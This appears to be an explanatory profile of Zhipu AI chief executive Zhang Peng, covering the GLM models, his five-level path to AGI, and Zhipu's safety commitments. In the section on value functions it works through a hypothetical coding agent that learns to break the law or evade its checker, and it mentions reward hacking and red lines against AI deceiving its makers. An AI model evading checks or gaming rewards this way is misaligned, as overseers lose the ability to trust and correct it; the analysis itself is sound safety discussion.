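# Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI: His Work, His Levels of AGI, and His Record on Safety and US Sanctions

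## Who is Zhang Peng, and what does he run?

Zhang Peng (张鹏) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that builds large language models. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can answer questions, write software or work through tasks on a computer. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University. It uses the name Z.ai abroad and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its models are called GLM, short for General Language Model.

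Zhipu has aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) since its founding. Zhang defines AGI modestly, for example as average human performance across many abilities, and divides the path to it into five levels. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it anything covered by US export rules.

### From Tsinghua to Zhipu

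Zhang entered Tsinghua in 1998 and earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science there. Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026), a short career profile, dates his doctorate to 2018. (The profile lists "1998" beside his bachelor's degree, but that can only be the year he entered.) He also spent years at the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in Tsinghua's computer science department. The group's products included AMiner, a search engine for research papers that the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie created in 2006. In a letter to staff, reprinted in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026), Tang recalled that the system began on one desktop computer and took ten years to reach ten million users. AMiner now belongs to Zhipu.

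Zhang has given two dates for the company's start. In July 2025 he told two Global Times reporters that Zhipu left Tsinghua in 2018 and took up large models in 2019 (刘 and 胡, *科技观察:智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点*). In a November 2026 speech in Changsha, covered by a Hunan news site, he said the company started in 2019 (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026, *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能*). The later date is better supported, because Simply Wall St's investor data page, *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, dates Zhang's appointment as chief executive to June 2019.

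Sources differ on who founded Zhipu. Tech Buzz China credits Zhang, "Wang Shaolan and others". Tang signs his letters as Zhipu's founder, and some accounts list only Tang and Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua computer scientist. The lists probably differ because some people count the professors behind the research and others count the people who set up and ran the firm.

### Zhang, Tang and Liu

Three people from Tsinghua hold the top posts. *智谱三杰* (2026), from the business publisher Caixin, names Tang as chief scientist, Zhang as chief executive and Liu Debing as chairman. Tang's and Zhang's public statements give some idea of who decides what, which is not clear from the titles.

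Tang speaks for the company's research. In a July 2026 letter, he told staff where the company would put its effort for the next two years. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that he also promised an "epic plus" model that summer, when a commenter on social media asked whether GLM could still keep up with its Chinese rivals. Zhang gives the interviews about customers, prices and business models. In his Changsha speech, he named four tasks that remain on the way to AGI, the same four that Tang had listed in the same order in his letter four months earlier. This suggests that Tang sets the agenda and Zhang presents it publicly, although the lists would also match if the two had worked it out together. Neither Tang's letter nor Zhang's interviews mention a decision by Liu, the chairman.

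Zhang's documented part in the science is small. The 2022 paper that introduced the GLM training method has seven authors, and Zhang is not one of them. Tang is listed last, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded the rival company Moonshot AI, is sixth. A "Peng Zhang" does appear near the end of the author list for the paper on GLM-130B, a larger model from the same year, just before Tang and another senior Tsinghua researcher. The name is very common, but the position would suit him. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the report on a much later model, lists seven technical leads and six advisers. Tang heads the advisers, and Zhang is in neither group. Tech Buzz China says Zhang "led GLM development", which fits these lists only if it means running the organisation that did the work.

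### The GLM models

The original GLM method trains a model to fill gaps in text. The training program cuts one or more runs of words from a passage, and the model writes them back one piece at a time. If the program cuts "in 1998" from "Zhang entered Tsinghua in 1998 to study computer science", the model receives the rest of the sentence and has to produce "in" and then "1998". Training raises the probability of "in" given the text around the gap, multiplied by the probability of "1998" given that text plus "in". OpenAI's GPT models predict each word from only the words to its left, whereas a GLM model uses the words on both sides of the gap. It still learns to write in order, as a chatbot must.

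Zhipu finished GLM-10B, a model with ten billion parameters, in 2021, according to 虎嗅's *智谱对标Anthropic还不够* (2026). Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. GLM-130B, thirteen times as large, followed in 2022. Tang's letter dates it to a year and a half before ChatGPT took off, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so that date can only fit the decision to build the model. Zhipu let anyone download GLM-130B, and Zhang says that Apple and OpenAI did so to compare it with other models. Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, in early 2023 and GLM-4 in January 2024.

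36氪 reports that Zhipu began moving resources towards programming in early 2025. Tang reasoned that with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, the exploration of chat was more or less finished, and that the next gains lay in models that reason, write code and act as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, was Zhipu's first flagship of this kind. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of general text, then on 8 trillion more from code, reasoning and agent work, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Zhipu ranked it third in the world and first in China by average score on twelve benchmarks that Zhipu had chosen itself. It had about half as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1.

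The sizes of later models come from a mixture of sources. Those for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 come from *智谱从 7440 亿到 3 万亿*, an investor's forum post on 东方财富网. Figures for the base model shared by GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 range from 743 to 753 billion parameters.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | Reasoning, coding and agent skills in one model |
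| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | A base model twice as large |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 750 billion | Takes in up to a million tokens at once |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | about 750 billion | Much longer training on top of the same base |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | over 700 billion | Layers that run repeatedly; image input |
| GLM-5.5 | not yet released | about 3 trillion | A base model four times as large |

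GLM-5.2 made Zhipu AI well known abroad. It placed second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on Code Arena, a ranking of models for programming. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, called it the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

GLM-5.3 reveals more about Zhipu's method because it kept the same base and expanded only the later training. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests tasks in a real command-line environment, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. On DeepSWE, which tests long software projects, it rose from 46.2 to 66.9. 吕 also reports that GLM-5.3 scored 34.5% at its highest setting on Zhipu's in-house coding test, compared with 39.5% for Claude Fable 5. All of these figures come from Zhipu.

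GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, uses a design called the Loop Transformer, which runs the model's intermediate results through one set of layers several times so that it can compute for longer without more parameters. Zhipu says the model matches the ability of models with two to three trillion parameters, according to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). The company also admits that the model easily starts thinking for very long stretches, but has found that this keeps improving the results. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes the model's new ability to work with images.

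It is still hard to say how good GLM-5.4 is. Zhipu had published no benchmark scores on release day. 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026) reports that early testers found it better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Moonshot model with some three trillion parameters. The day before, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) had ranked it below the best American models, based on a preview.

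Zhipu's attempt to catch up depends on GLM-5.5. Its managers expected to release the model in December 2026, according to 吕 (2026) in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*. Four days after that report, Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that, according to insiders, new US limits on renting chips abroad could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

### Why GPT-3, and why sell access

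Zhang gave his longest explanation of the company's main choices in an interview with Fang Sanwen, founder of the investors' forum Xueqiu. Geopolitechs published the interview in English as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*.

Zhang dates the turn to large models to 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Until then, his team had worked on dialogue and question answering with a chain of separate programs. One found the structure of a sentence, another labeled its nouns and verbs, and after further steps the system tried to understand the sentence. The team was never satisfied with the results. GPT-3 responded to the sentence directly, often far better than the old systems, and Zhang saw this as a change in the field's whole approach. Few in China agreed at the time. He told 刘 and 胡 that many people could not see why anyone should train a general model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters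 when a hundred million were enough for a particular task.

Zhipu calls its business model Model as a Service, or MaaS. Customers pay for access to a model through a platform and build it into their own products. At first, the company concentrated on academic uses. A separate outside team tried selling models as a service and found more kinds of customer, and Zhipu then absorbed the team. Zhang compares MaaS to water or electricity, which have to be standard, cheap and easy to connect, but he does not think it is the final form of the industry. His examples include a Chinese social platform that needed mass translation when foreign users suddenly arrived, and Samsung phones that search and edit a user's pictures without sending them to a server. Like the Samsung example, much of Zhipu's work has not resembled a utility. 虎嗅 notes that in 2025 most of the company's revenue still came from installing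 models on customers' own systems.

### Open weights and rising prices

Zhipu also gives away much of what it sells. It publishes its models' weights (their trained parameters), so anyone can download a model and run it without paying. Since July 2025 it has done so under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Asked why, Zhang told 刘 and 胡 that openness matters to science and to national strategy, and that a release at that moment could make researchers and industry rethink AGI and the next way of computing. He contrasted this with OpenAI, which he called fully closed. These public-spirited reasons don't explain how giving models away helps Zhipu's business. A remark to Fang about DeepSeek comes closer. Zhang said DeepSeek's low costs mattered less than its giving away its technology, which "had a huge impact on the market". Zhipu is more cautious with GLM-5.4, releasing it first to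 paying subscribers, then to other developers after a safety assessment, with the weights to follow at a later date.

Zhang puts the base model before applications because, he argues, everything the company sells depends on how good that model is. He also rejects the case for small specialist models. He argues that anyone with enough medical or legal data to train one could add that data to a general model's training, and in his experience the general model then usually performs better. He expects the cost of developing base models to leave only a few companies making them, rather than just one, while the technology is still moving fast. He also describes an unnamed large internet company that started early, pressed its model team to make money too soon, and replaced the team when it failed.

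Zhang applies the same reasoning to prices. He gives the example of face recognition, where further gains hardly mattered once accuracy reached 97 or 98%, every supplier caught up and margins collapsed. Language models are still improving quickly, so whoever is ahead can charge more.

Zhipu has done so. At the launch of GLM-4.5 developers paid as little as 0.8 yuan for a million tokens of input and 2 yuan for a million of output. For GLM-5.2 the rates that 吕 gives are 8 and 28 yuan, ten and fourteen times as much within a year, and Zhipu kept them for GLM-5.3, according to 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. In the first quarter of 2026 alone the company raised its prices by 83%, and usage still grew to several times that of a year before. (GLM-5.2 remained cheap by American standards, at roughly an eighth of the cost of Claude Fable 5 in 虎嗅's comparison.)

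In March 2026 Zhang attributed the higher price per token to agents, saying that an agent's task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a simple question. Heavier use alone explains larger bills but not a higher rate, since customers already pay by the token. His explanation makes more sense given Zhipu's shortage of computing power, which was severe enough that the company restricted new sign-ups in February. When capacity is fixed, heavier use by each customer raises the value of each token.

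### An American path and a Chinese one

Fang also asked what the United States and China are competing over. Zhang answered that the two countries have different philosophies of development. In his view, American companies pursue the extreme frontier, with capital and effort concentrated in a few firms, while China cares more about certainty and wide access. He said China must not fall too far behind in research, but at every stage it tries to use what it has to make ordinary industries more productive, watching costs and returns closely. He compared this to laying eggs along the way. He described the American approach as going from zero to one, and the Chinese approach as going from one to ten and from ten to a hundred.

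Tang's letter of 11 July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this picture. In it he announces a plan called "Touch High" (摸高), under which Zhipu will spend two years investing in the next step towards AGI and will not chase short-term income from applications. He presents this as a deliberate break with an industry that is hurrying to make money. He writes that other companies ring the bell on the day they list their shares, while Zhipu went back to zero and returned to research on base models. Near the end he writes "不登顶，就是失败" (not to reach the summit is to fail). A founder's letter to staff is meant to rouse, and Tang also promises to keep the strongest models open to every developer, which is close to Zhang's wide access. Still, Tang's order of priorities is the one Zhang calls American.

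Zhang's own answers about Zhipu, rather than China, point the same way. Asked whether research spending is for leading in models or improving products, he said, "Definitely the former." He also told Fang that it is much harder in China to gather such sums in a small set of firms, and that Zhipu cannot match the big Chinese platforms in computing power. By his account, the Chinese path is frugal partly because resources are limited. Tang's letter mentions foreign companies planning clusters of one or two million chips but gives no such figure for Zhipu.

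## What are his levels of AGI, and how far does he say models have come?

Zhang Peng has given different lists of the five levels, L1 to L5, on the path to AGI. He gave one in a speech in November 2024. A month later Zhang Fan, Zhipu's chief operating officer, went through it level by level in a conference talk that the technology outlet 量子位 (2024) published. Zhang Peng gave a different list in the interview with Fang on Geopolitechs. The English text is undated, but the interview probably took place in 2026. In it he says that foreign users flooded a Chinese social platform "last year", which happened in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok.

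### Two lists of five

The table sets both lists beside the five levels that OpenAI drew up in 2024.

| Level | Zhipu, late 2024 | Zhang's interview with Fang | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Language and other modalities, such as images | Knowledge learning and compression | Chatbots |
| L2 | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoners |
| L3 | Tool use | Self-learning | Agents |
| L4 | Self-learning | Rudimentary consciousness | Innovators |
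| L5 | Going beyond humans to investigate scientific laws | Full consciousness | Organisations |

Zhang Fan presented the 2024 list as Zhipu's own take on the question OpenAI had tried to answer, and Zhang Peng has said that OpenAI's levels resemble his first three. A chatbot needs language, a reasoner has to solve hard problems, and an agent acts through tools. Above that, OpenAI's levels describe what an AI can do, with "innovators" that help people invent things and "organisations" that do the work of a whole company, while Zhipu's L4, self-learning, describes how a model improves. Zhipu's top level, research into the laws of nature, is closer to OpenAI's innovators than to its organisations.

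Zhang Fan gave examples for the lower levels. He said Zhipu's models did very well at language and could basically pass the Turing test, in which a person chats with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. For reasoning, he pointed to OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. His examples of tool use were models that send requests to other programs, for instance to fetch data, and agents that operate the screen of a phone, computer or even a car as a person would.

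He also explained why self-learning needs its own level. People teach a model partly by labelling data, which means marking the right answers, and the model improves as they label more. Once the model is as good as they are, their answers are no better than its own, so it needs another way to learn. He named two Zhipu projects, GLM-zero and GLM-OS, as attempts at self-learning. He admitted that L5 was not very clearly defined yet, but said it pointed towards an AI that could take on ultimate questions such as the origin of the world.

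On the list that Zhang gave Fang, tool use no longer has a level and self-learning drops from L4 to L3. The definition of L5 changes more, from doing science beyond human ability in 2024 to being fully conscious in the interview.

L1 also has a new name, "Compression", which probably refers to the link between predicting text and storing it. If a model gives the next word a probability of p, a computer can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and ten bits when p is 1/1,024. A model that predicts text better can therefore store it in less space, and to predict text well, a model has to learn much of the knowledge in it.

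Zhang did not tell Fang why the lists differ. Tool use may have become ordinary once GLM-4.5 had agent skills built in. Or the list that includes consciousness may be the older one, since Zhang said that Zhipu "once divided" the path that way.

The level numbers mean different things on the two lists. For example, Zhang told Fang that he dislikes wandering around shops and would rather have AutoGLM, Zhipu's phone agent, pick out a few products, put them in the cart and look for the best price, leaving him to confirm and pay. On the 2024 list this is L3, because the agent uses a phone as a tool. On the other list it is L2 at most. Choosing products and planning the steps takes reasoning, but AutoGLM would reach L3 only if it also taught itself, say by working out from failed orders how a shop's new checkout works and remembering it next time. A report that Zhipu has "reached L3" could therefore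 refer to a phone assistant or to a model that teaches itself.

### How far along are the models?

In the November 2024 speech, Zhang put the models' reasoning at about 60% of human level. He said their success rate at using tools had risen from about 20% to nearly 40%.

The tool-use figures are easier to interpret. A success rate is the share of tasks finished, so it must come from some test, and the models still failed more than half of that test. The rate does not carry over to other tasks, since an agent that fails 60% of one set might complete nearly all of an easier one. "60% of human level" is much vaguer. It could mean that models solved 60% of the problems people can solve, or that they earned 60% of a typical person's marks in an exam, or it could just be Zhang's impression that they were a bit more than halfway there. Checking the figure would require the problems and people's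 results on them.

He told Fang that large models had probably got to "somewhere around the middle stage of self-learning", but gave no figure. On the 2024 list, that is halfway through L4. In 2024, models were partway through tool use, which was then L3. The levels have since been renumbered, so comparing only the level numbers would make it look as if models had hardly moved.

Tang gave some evidence for judging this placement in a post of 17 September 2026. He described how an agent built on GLM-5.3 did most of the work of getting a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, running on Chinese-made chips. The work took two weeks and let the system process 3.2 times as much text in a given time. Tang thought the speed-up mattered less than the layers of automatic checks his team had built for the agent. Such checks are one answer to Zhang Fan's labelling problem. If a program can test whether the software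 runs correctly and how fast, nobody has to mark the agent's work, and each task the agent finishes can become training material for its successor.

This is real evidence of a model helping to improve the system it runs on, and of a way to train the next model. The model is still some way from teaching itself, since people built the checks and chose the task. Tang wrote that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, was still far off, though a small loop had started to run. That is a later and more cautious assessment than "the middle stage". Zhang also told Fang that some researchers consider catastrophic forgetting unsolved. This is a model's tendency to lose old skills when it trains on new material, and it would be a serious problem for any model meant to keep learning on its own.

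### At which level does AGI arrive?

Zhang told Fang that AGI has no authoritative definition, and that people can probably achieve it as long as they define it sensibly. He said Zhipu has had its own definition since it was founded, but he did not state it. Instead he offered what he called one view, that an AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across various capabilities. He likes this kind of definition because it refers only to behaviour, so developers can see what people can do and work backwards to the skills a model needs.

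"Average human level across capabilities" can mean matching the average person on the mean of all abilities or on each ability separately. Suppose the average person scores 100 on each of two abilities, and a model scores 180 on one and 40 on the other. The model's mean is 110, so it meets the first standard but not the second. Today's models are similarly uneven, so whether they count as AGI could depend on which meaning Zhang intends.

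Zhipu's commercial aims do not settle the matter. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, the company gives its sole objective as "enabling machines to think like humans". It also offers investors a formula:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

The company gives no unit for the upper bound, so nobody can calculate the product. More importantly, raising the upper bound means improving a model's strongest abilities, but reaching the human average may require improving its weakest ones.

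The bigger difficulty is consciousness. Zhang called L1 to L5 the path to AGI, and said that the real difference between people and machines lies in the last two levels, because people have self-awareness and know that "I am me". A model that matched the average person at every task but had no sense of itself would be AGI by the behavioural definition, yet it would not have got past L3 on the list he gave Fang. So either AGI comes before the last two levels, or it requires consciousness and the behavioural definition is incomplete. Zhang did not say which, and he offered no test for whether a model had reached L4.

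Zhang told Fang that public debate about whether machines can think has basically not got beyond the nine objections Alan Turing answered in 1950. One was that a machine without consciousness cannot really think. Turing replied that people have only behaviour to go on with each other too. Zhang follows Turing when he defines AGI. He also defends judging a model by its inputs and outputs, arguing that the human brain is a black box as well. But if outputs are all we can judge, it is hard to see how anyone could tell full consciousness from a very good imitation.

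Zhang could answer that by consciousness he means a set of abilities, as his example of knowing that "I am me" suggests. A system with a working model of itself should be able to recognise its own earlier work, predict which questions it will get wrong, and keep track of what it has done from week to week. Researchers can test all of these abilities. L4 would then mean having some of them and L5 having all of them. Since average people have them too, full AGI would arrive at L5, which would be consistent with the behavioural definition.

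This is a reasonable way to repair the scheme, but Zhang has not proposed it, and one of his remarks fits it badly. He told Fang that AI "obviously" cannot know that "I am me" yet. Any chatbot will write "I am me" on request, so he must mean something more than that. If he means a set of abilities, whether AI has them is not obvious without testing.

### Superintelligence by 2030, and the limits of scaling

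Zhang was also wary of definitions when reporters asked him about artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that exceeds human intelligence, at the launch of GLM-4.6 on 30 September 2025. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that ASI could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang replied that the concept was too vague for a specific timeline, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). He said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 "might mean surpassing humans in one or several aspects", while AI would probably still fall far short of people in many others.

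Reuters opened its story by saying that ASI may be available by 2030, which makes Zhang sound bolder than he was. Surpassing people in one respect is a very low bar. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did so in 1997, and Zhang discussed that match with Fang as a sign that machine intelligence had reached a certain threshold. By late 2026 AI was also ahead of people in parts of mathematics and programming, so the "several aspects" part of his forecast came true more than three years early.

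His claim that AI will still fall far short in many areas is the risky part of the forecast. If AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace, that claim may look too pessimistic well before 2030, at least for work that people do on a computer. Zhipu's own tests show that the models are still uneven, and neither GLM-5.3 nor Claude Fable 5 reached 40% on its in-house coding test. But without human results on the same tasks, those scores don't show that people do better. Zhang also didn't say which areas he meant, which makes his claim harder to disprove.

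His view of scaling has held up better. In late 2024, many people in the industry feared that scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power, was running out of gains. Zhang Peng argued that year that the worry was premature. Zhang Fan began the December talk with the same worry and answered it with a chart showing that the industry's score on one benchmark had risen from 60 to almost 90 in two years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score near the top of a test may only mean that the test has become too easy.

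By the time he spoke to Fang, Zhang was arguing more generally that the perceived bottleneck in AI keeps changing. He said people first blamed algorithms, then feared that the internet would run out of usable text, then worried about chips, and now suspect algorithms again. Some expect a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. He called this "an upward spiral" and compared the gap between ambition and resources to osmotic pressure, which draws in new money and methods. This is a fair description of AI's history, and it fits the booms and winters he discussed with Fang. It's less useful as a forecast, because he could describe any slowdown, however long, as part of the spiral.

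The results of 2026 support his claim that the ceiling was not close, but they also show that "more parameters and more data" was too narrow a view of where progress would come from. GLM-5.3 made large gains on an unchanged base, and Zhipu did not enlarge GLM-5.4 either. Zhang had credited DeepSeek with showing that developers need not keep "scaling blindly", and Zhipu has since taken much the same approach. Worries about data also had some basis, as Tang's letter of July 2026 warned that high-quality human data would soon run out. The much larger GLM-5.5 will be a more direct test of what size alone still adds.

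### From five levels to four tasks

In his Changsha speech of 9 November 2026, which 王 and colleagues covered, Zhang explained each of the four tasks he shares with Tang. Tang's July letter is more detailed.

Zhang began with long tasks, which are open-ended, take more time and collaborators, and may have no standard answer. He gave software development as an example, while Tang gave the design of a new kind of cancer drug, which a model would have to break into thousands of smaller jobs. Tang also wants a new memory design so that the model can learn and remember throughout a project.

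The next level was systems of autonomous agents, in which "digital employees" divide up work as people do. The Standard reported that in Tang's version, the agents also debate, review each other's code and allocate resources. This is the closest either man comes to OpenAI's top level, AI that can do the work of an organisation.

Zhang's third task was full self-training, or turning computing power into fuel for a model's evolution. Tang's letter explains how this might work. Zhipu would build a factory for synthetic data and have AI systems compete with one another, so that they produce knowledge that no person has written down. Inside a secure test environment, a system would also be able to rewrite its own code, and its progress would no longer depend on how fast human engineers can work. Zhang did not go that far in Changsha, at least in the published account. He ended with safety governance,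 which he wants to advance in step with superintelligence. (36氪 listed only the other three when it summed up Zhipu's new bets in July.)

Long tasks and self-training may be hard to combine. The chip work that Tang described in September suited self-training because a program could check the result. A long task with no standard answer has no such check, and a model that trains on its own judgement of its work may only learn to produce work it rates highly, without the work getting better. Neither Zhang nor Tang has explained how Zhipu would solve this problem.

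The four tasks fit the 2024 levels much better than the levels Zhang gave Fang. Long tasks and teams of agents both extend tool use, which was L3 in 2024, and self-training was L4. Tang's cancer drug comes close to the scientific research at L5. None of the tasks requires a conscious machine, and the published account of the speech does not mention consciousness.

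## What has he said about AI safety, and what has Zhipu done?

In March 2024 Zhang Peng signed a statement warning that AI could bring catastrophic or even existential risks within people's lifetimes. Eight months later he told an audience that it was too early to worry about AI ruling humanity. These positions are compatible, since a danger can be real but not imminent, but they imply different amounts of safety work now. Zhipu has also made safety promises, and by June 2026 it had not kept the most specific one, which was to publish a safety framework.

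### Zhang's remarks since 2024

The March statement came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, called Zhang's signature notable because he had not previously expressed major concern about such risks. In May, in the UK government's press release from the AI summit in Seoul, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Zhang called AI safety a "crucial responsibility" and said developers must align AI with human values and ethical standards.

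Zhang made his remark about AI ruling humanity in the November 2024 speech where he put the models' reasoning at about 60% of human level. He may have thought the models were too weak to do that. But he and the scientists in Beijing had asked for tests to be ready before the danger became serious.

Zhang was more optimistic in his interview with Fang. When Fang asked about people losing their jobs to AI, Zhang replied that people have feared replacement in every great upheaval, have adapted each time, and have often ended up living better. He said AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution.

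This argument is weak when applied to a technology he considers new in kind. In the same answer, he said that people only know how to deal with other people and have never had to live alongside AI. Later in the interview, he said that people can only extrapolate from the past, so they cannot predict what lies outside their experience. If he is right, we can infer little about superintelligence from having survived the steam engine.

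Zhang also contrasted deep learning's black boxes with early AI systems, which were "white boxes" built from rules a person could read. According to Geopolitechs, he said that even a model arbitrarily close to a human could be copied but not fully taken apart to show exactly why it works. He was discussing how to reproduce intelligence, but the same limit matters for safety, because a developer who can only check a model's outputs has to guess how it will behave outside the tests.

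### Writing ethics into a value function

Zhang made his most concrete safety proposal in a speech in Changsha in November 2026, where safety governance was the last of his four tasks. 王 and colleagues' summary says he wants superintelligence and superalignment to advance together, and ethics, laws and regulations to go into the model's value function. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. The speech was mainly about being "trustworthy", but the published account mostly uses that word to mean running models on Chinese chips and code that Zhipu controls.

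In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a score to what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given point *s*:

V(*s*) = the expected total of all later rewards, starting from *s*

Strictly speaking, nobody can write a law into a value function, because a system learns it from experience. Developers do design the reward function, so Zhang presumably means that they should put the rules there, where they would shape the model's estimates and behaviour.

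Suppose Zhipu trains a coding agent this way. The agent earns 10 points for each finished job and loses 20 whenever a checking program catches it breaking the law. If it obeys the law, it finishes 60% of its jobs and averages 6 points. If it copies protected code, it finishes all of them and averages 10 − 20*p* points, where *p* is the share of breaches the checker catches. Obeying the law scores higher only if *p* is above 20%. If the checker catches 10% of breaches, copying averages 8 points, and training will push the agent towards copying even though the reward includes a penalty for breaking the law.

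A fine of 50 points would fix this example, because copying would then earn only 5. But it might also teach the agent to avoid legal work that the checker often flags by mistake. More seriously, the agent could learn to evade the checker rather than obey the law. Both habits can earn the same reward while the checker is running, so nobody can tell from the scores which one the agent has learned.

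Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored. In 2024 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Shanghai AI Lab had used three rounds of training on human preferences to reduce reward hacking in its InternLM2 model. According to the newsletter, the lab seemed to have tested mainly whether the model performed better, and much less whether it was safer.

In the published account of his proposal, Zhang also does not say whether Zhipu, the Chinese government or somebody else would write the rules. Developers use GLM models in countries with different laws. Law and ethics can also conflict, for example when a government bans truthful reporting that most people would think right to publish. Anyone designing a single score has to settle such conflicts, and the newsletter cites earlier research on how hard it is for one reward function to represent a diverse society.

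TechNode reports that in a July 2026 letter, Tang Jie listed "extreme safety governance" among Zhipu's technical priorities and singled out mechanistic interpretability as a major direction for safety research. Researchers in this field try to understand the black box by looking inside a model for the patterns of activity that produce its decisions. They often change a pattern to see whether the output changes. If the method worked well enough, they might be able to tell an agent that obeys the law from one that avoids the checker. That is a long way off for models of GLM's size, and TechNode's short report gives no budget or timetable.

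To advance superintelligence and superalignment "together", Zhipu would have to slow down if alignment fell behind. The company agreed to something close to this in Seoul.

### What Zhipu and Zhang signed

Zhipu was one of sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that it was the only Chinese one, although others had been approached. (The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.)

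The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework has to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with examples, and explain what the company will do if a model comes near a threshold. If the company cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model.

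Zhipu says it has not published such a framework. In a survey of the companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

Zhipu hinted at a reason in another answer, saying it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial, but had not published it because the field was moving fast and many solutions were still uncertain. This is true of the field, but it does not excuse the missing framework. Under the Seoul text, companies can revise their approach as the science changes, as long as they explain the changes in public. They can also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information,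 but Zhipu did not cite either reason.

Zhipu also told the institute that it has a written policy of notifying a regulator when testing shows that a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. So Zhipu may have a threshold that outsiders cannot see, which would leave them unable to tell whether a GLM model has come close to it.

The French company Mistral also signed in Seoul, and the institute found that it, like Zhipu, had published no framework. Publishing one does not guarantee much, since reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause, but it does give critics something to hold a company to.

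In December 2024 Zhipu signed a Chinese counterpart under its legal name, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the seventeen signatories agreed to set up safety teams under a named leader, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases. They also agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but did not commit to stopping a model that falls short of them. Singer suggests that firm red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to reassure companies after years of tough regulation.

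Zhipu has done part of this. In the survey, it described a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), safety classifiers and controls for its online service. It also said that the last version of its flagship it safety-tested was the one it released. Zhipu reports much less publicly about risks, as the outside test of GLM-5.2 shows. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the successor to these commitments, adds a promise to assess how people might misuse frontier systems, but the published text lists no signatories.

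The March 2024 statement is the strictest of the three documents but the least binding. Zhang signed it as one of 24 experts, and AI Safety in China noted that it commits Zhipu to no concrete measures. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024) sets five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these. The experts also asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

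Zhipu has not said what share of its spending goes to safety. A team of about a dozen people would almost certainly account for far less than a third at a company that trains models with 750 billion parameters. The institute had asked companies to distinguish everyday product safety from longer-term research, but Zhipu listed only product safety. Tang's interpretability work may have changed this since.

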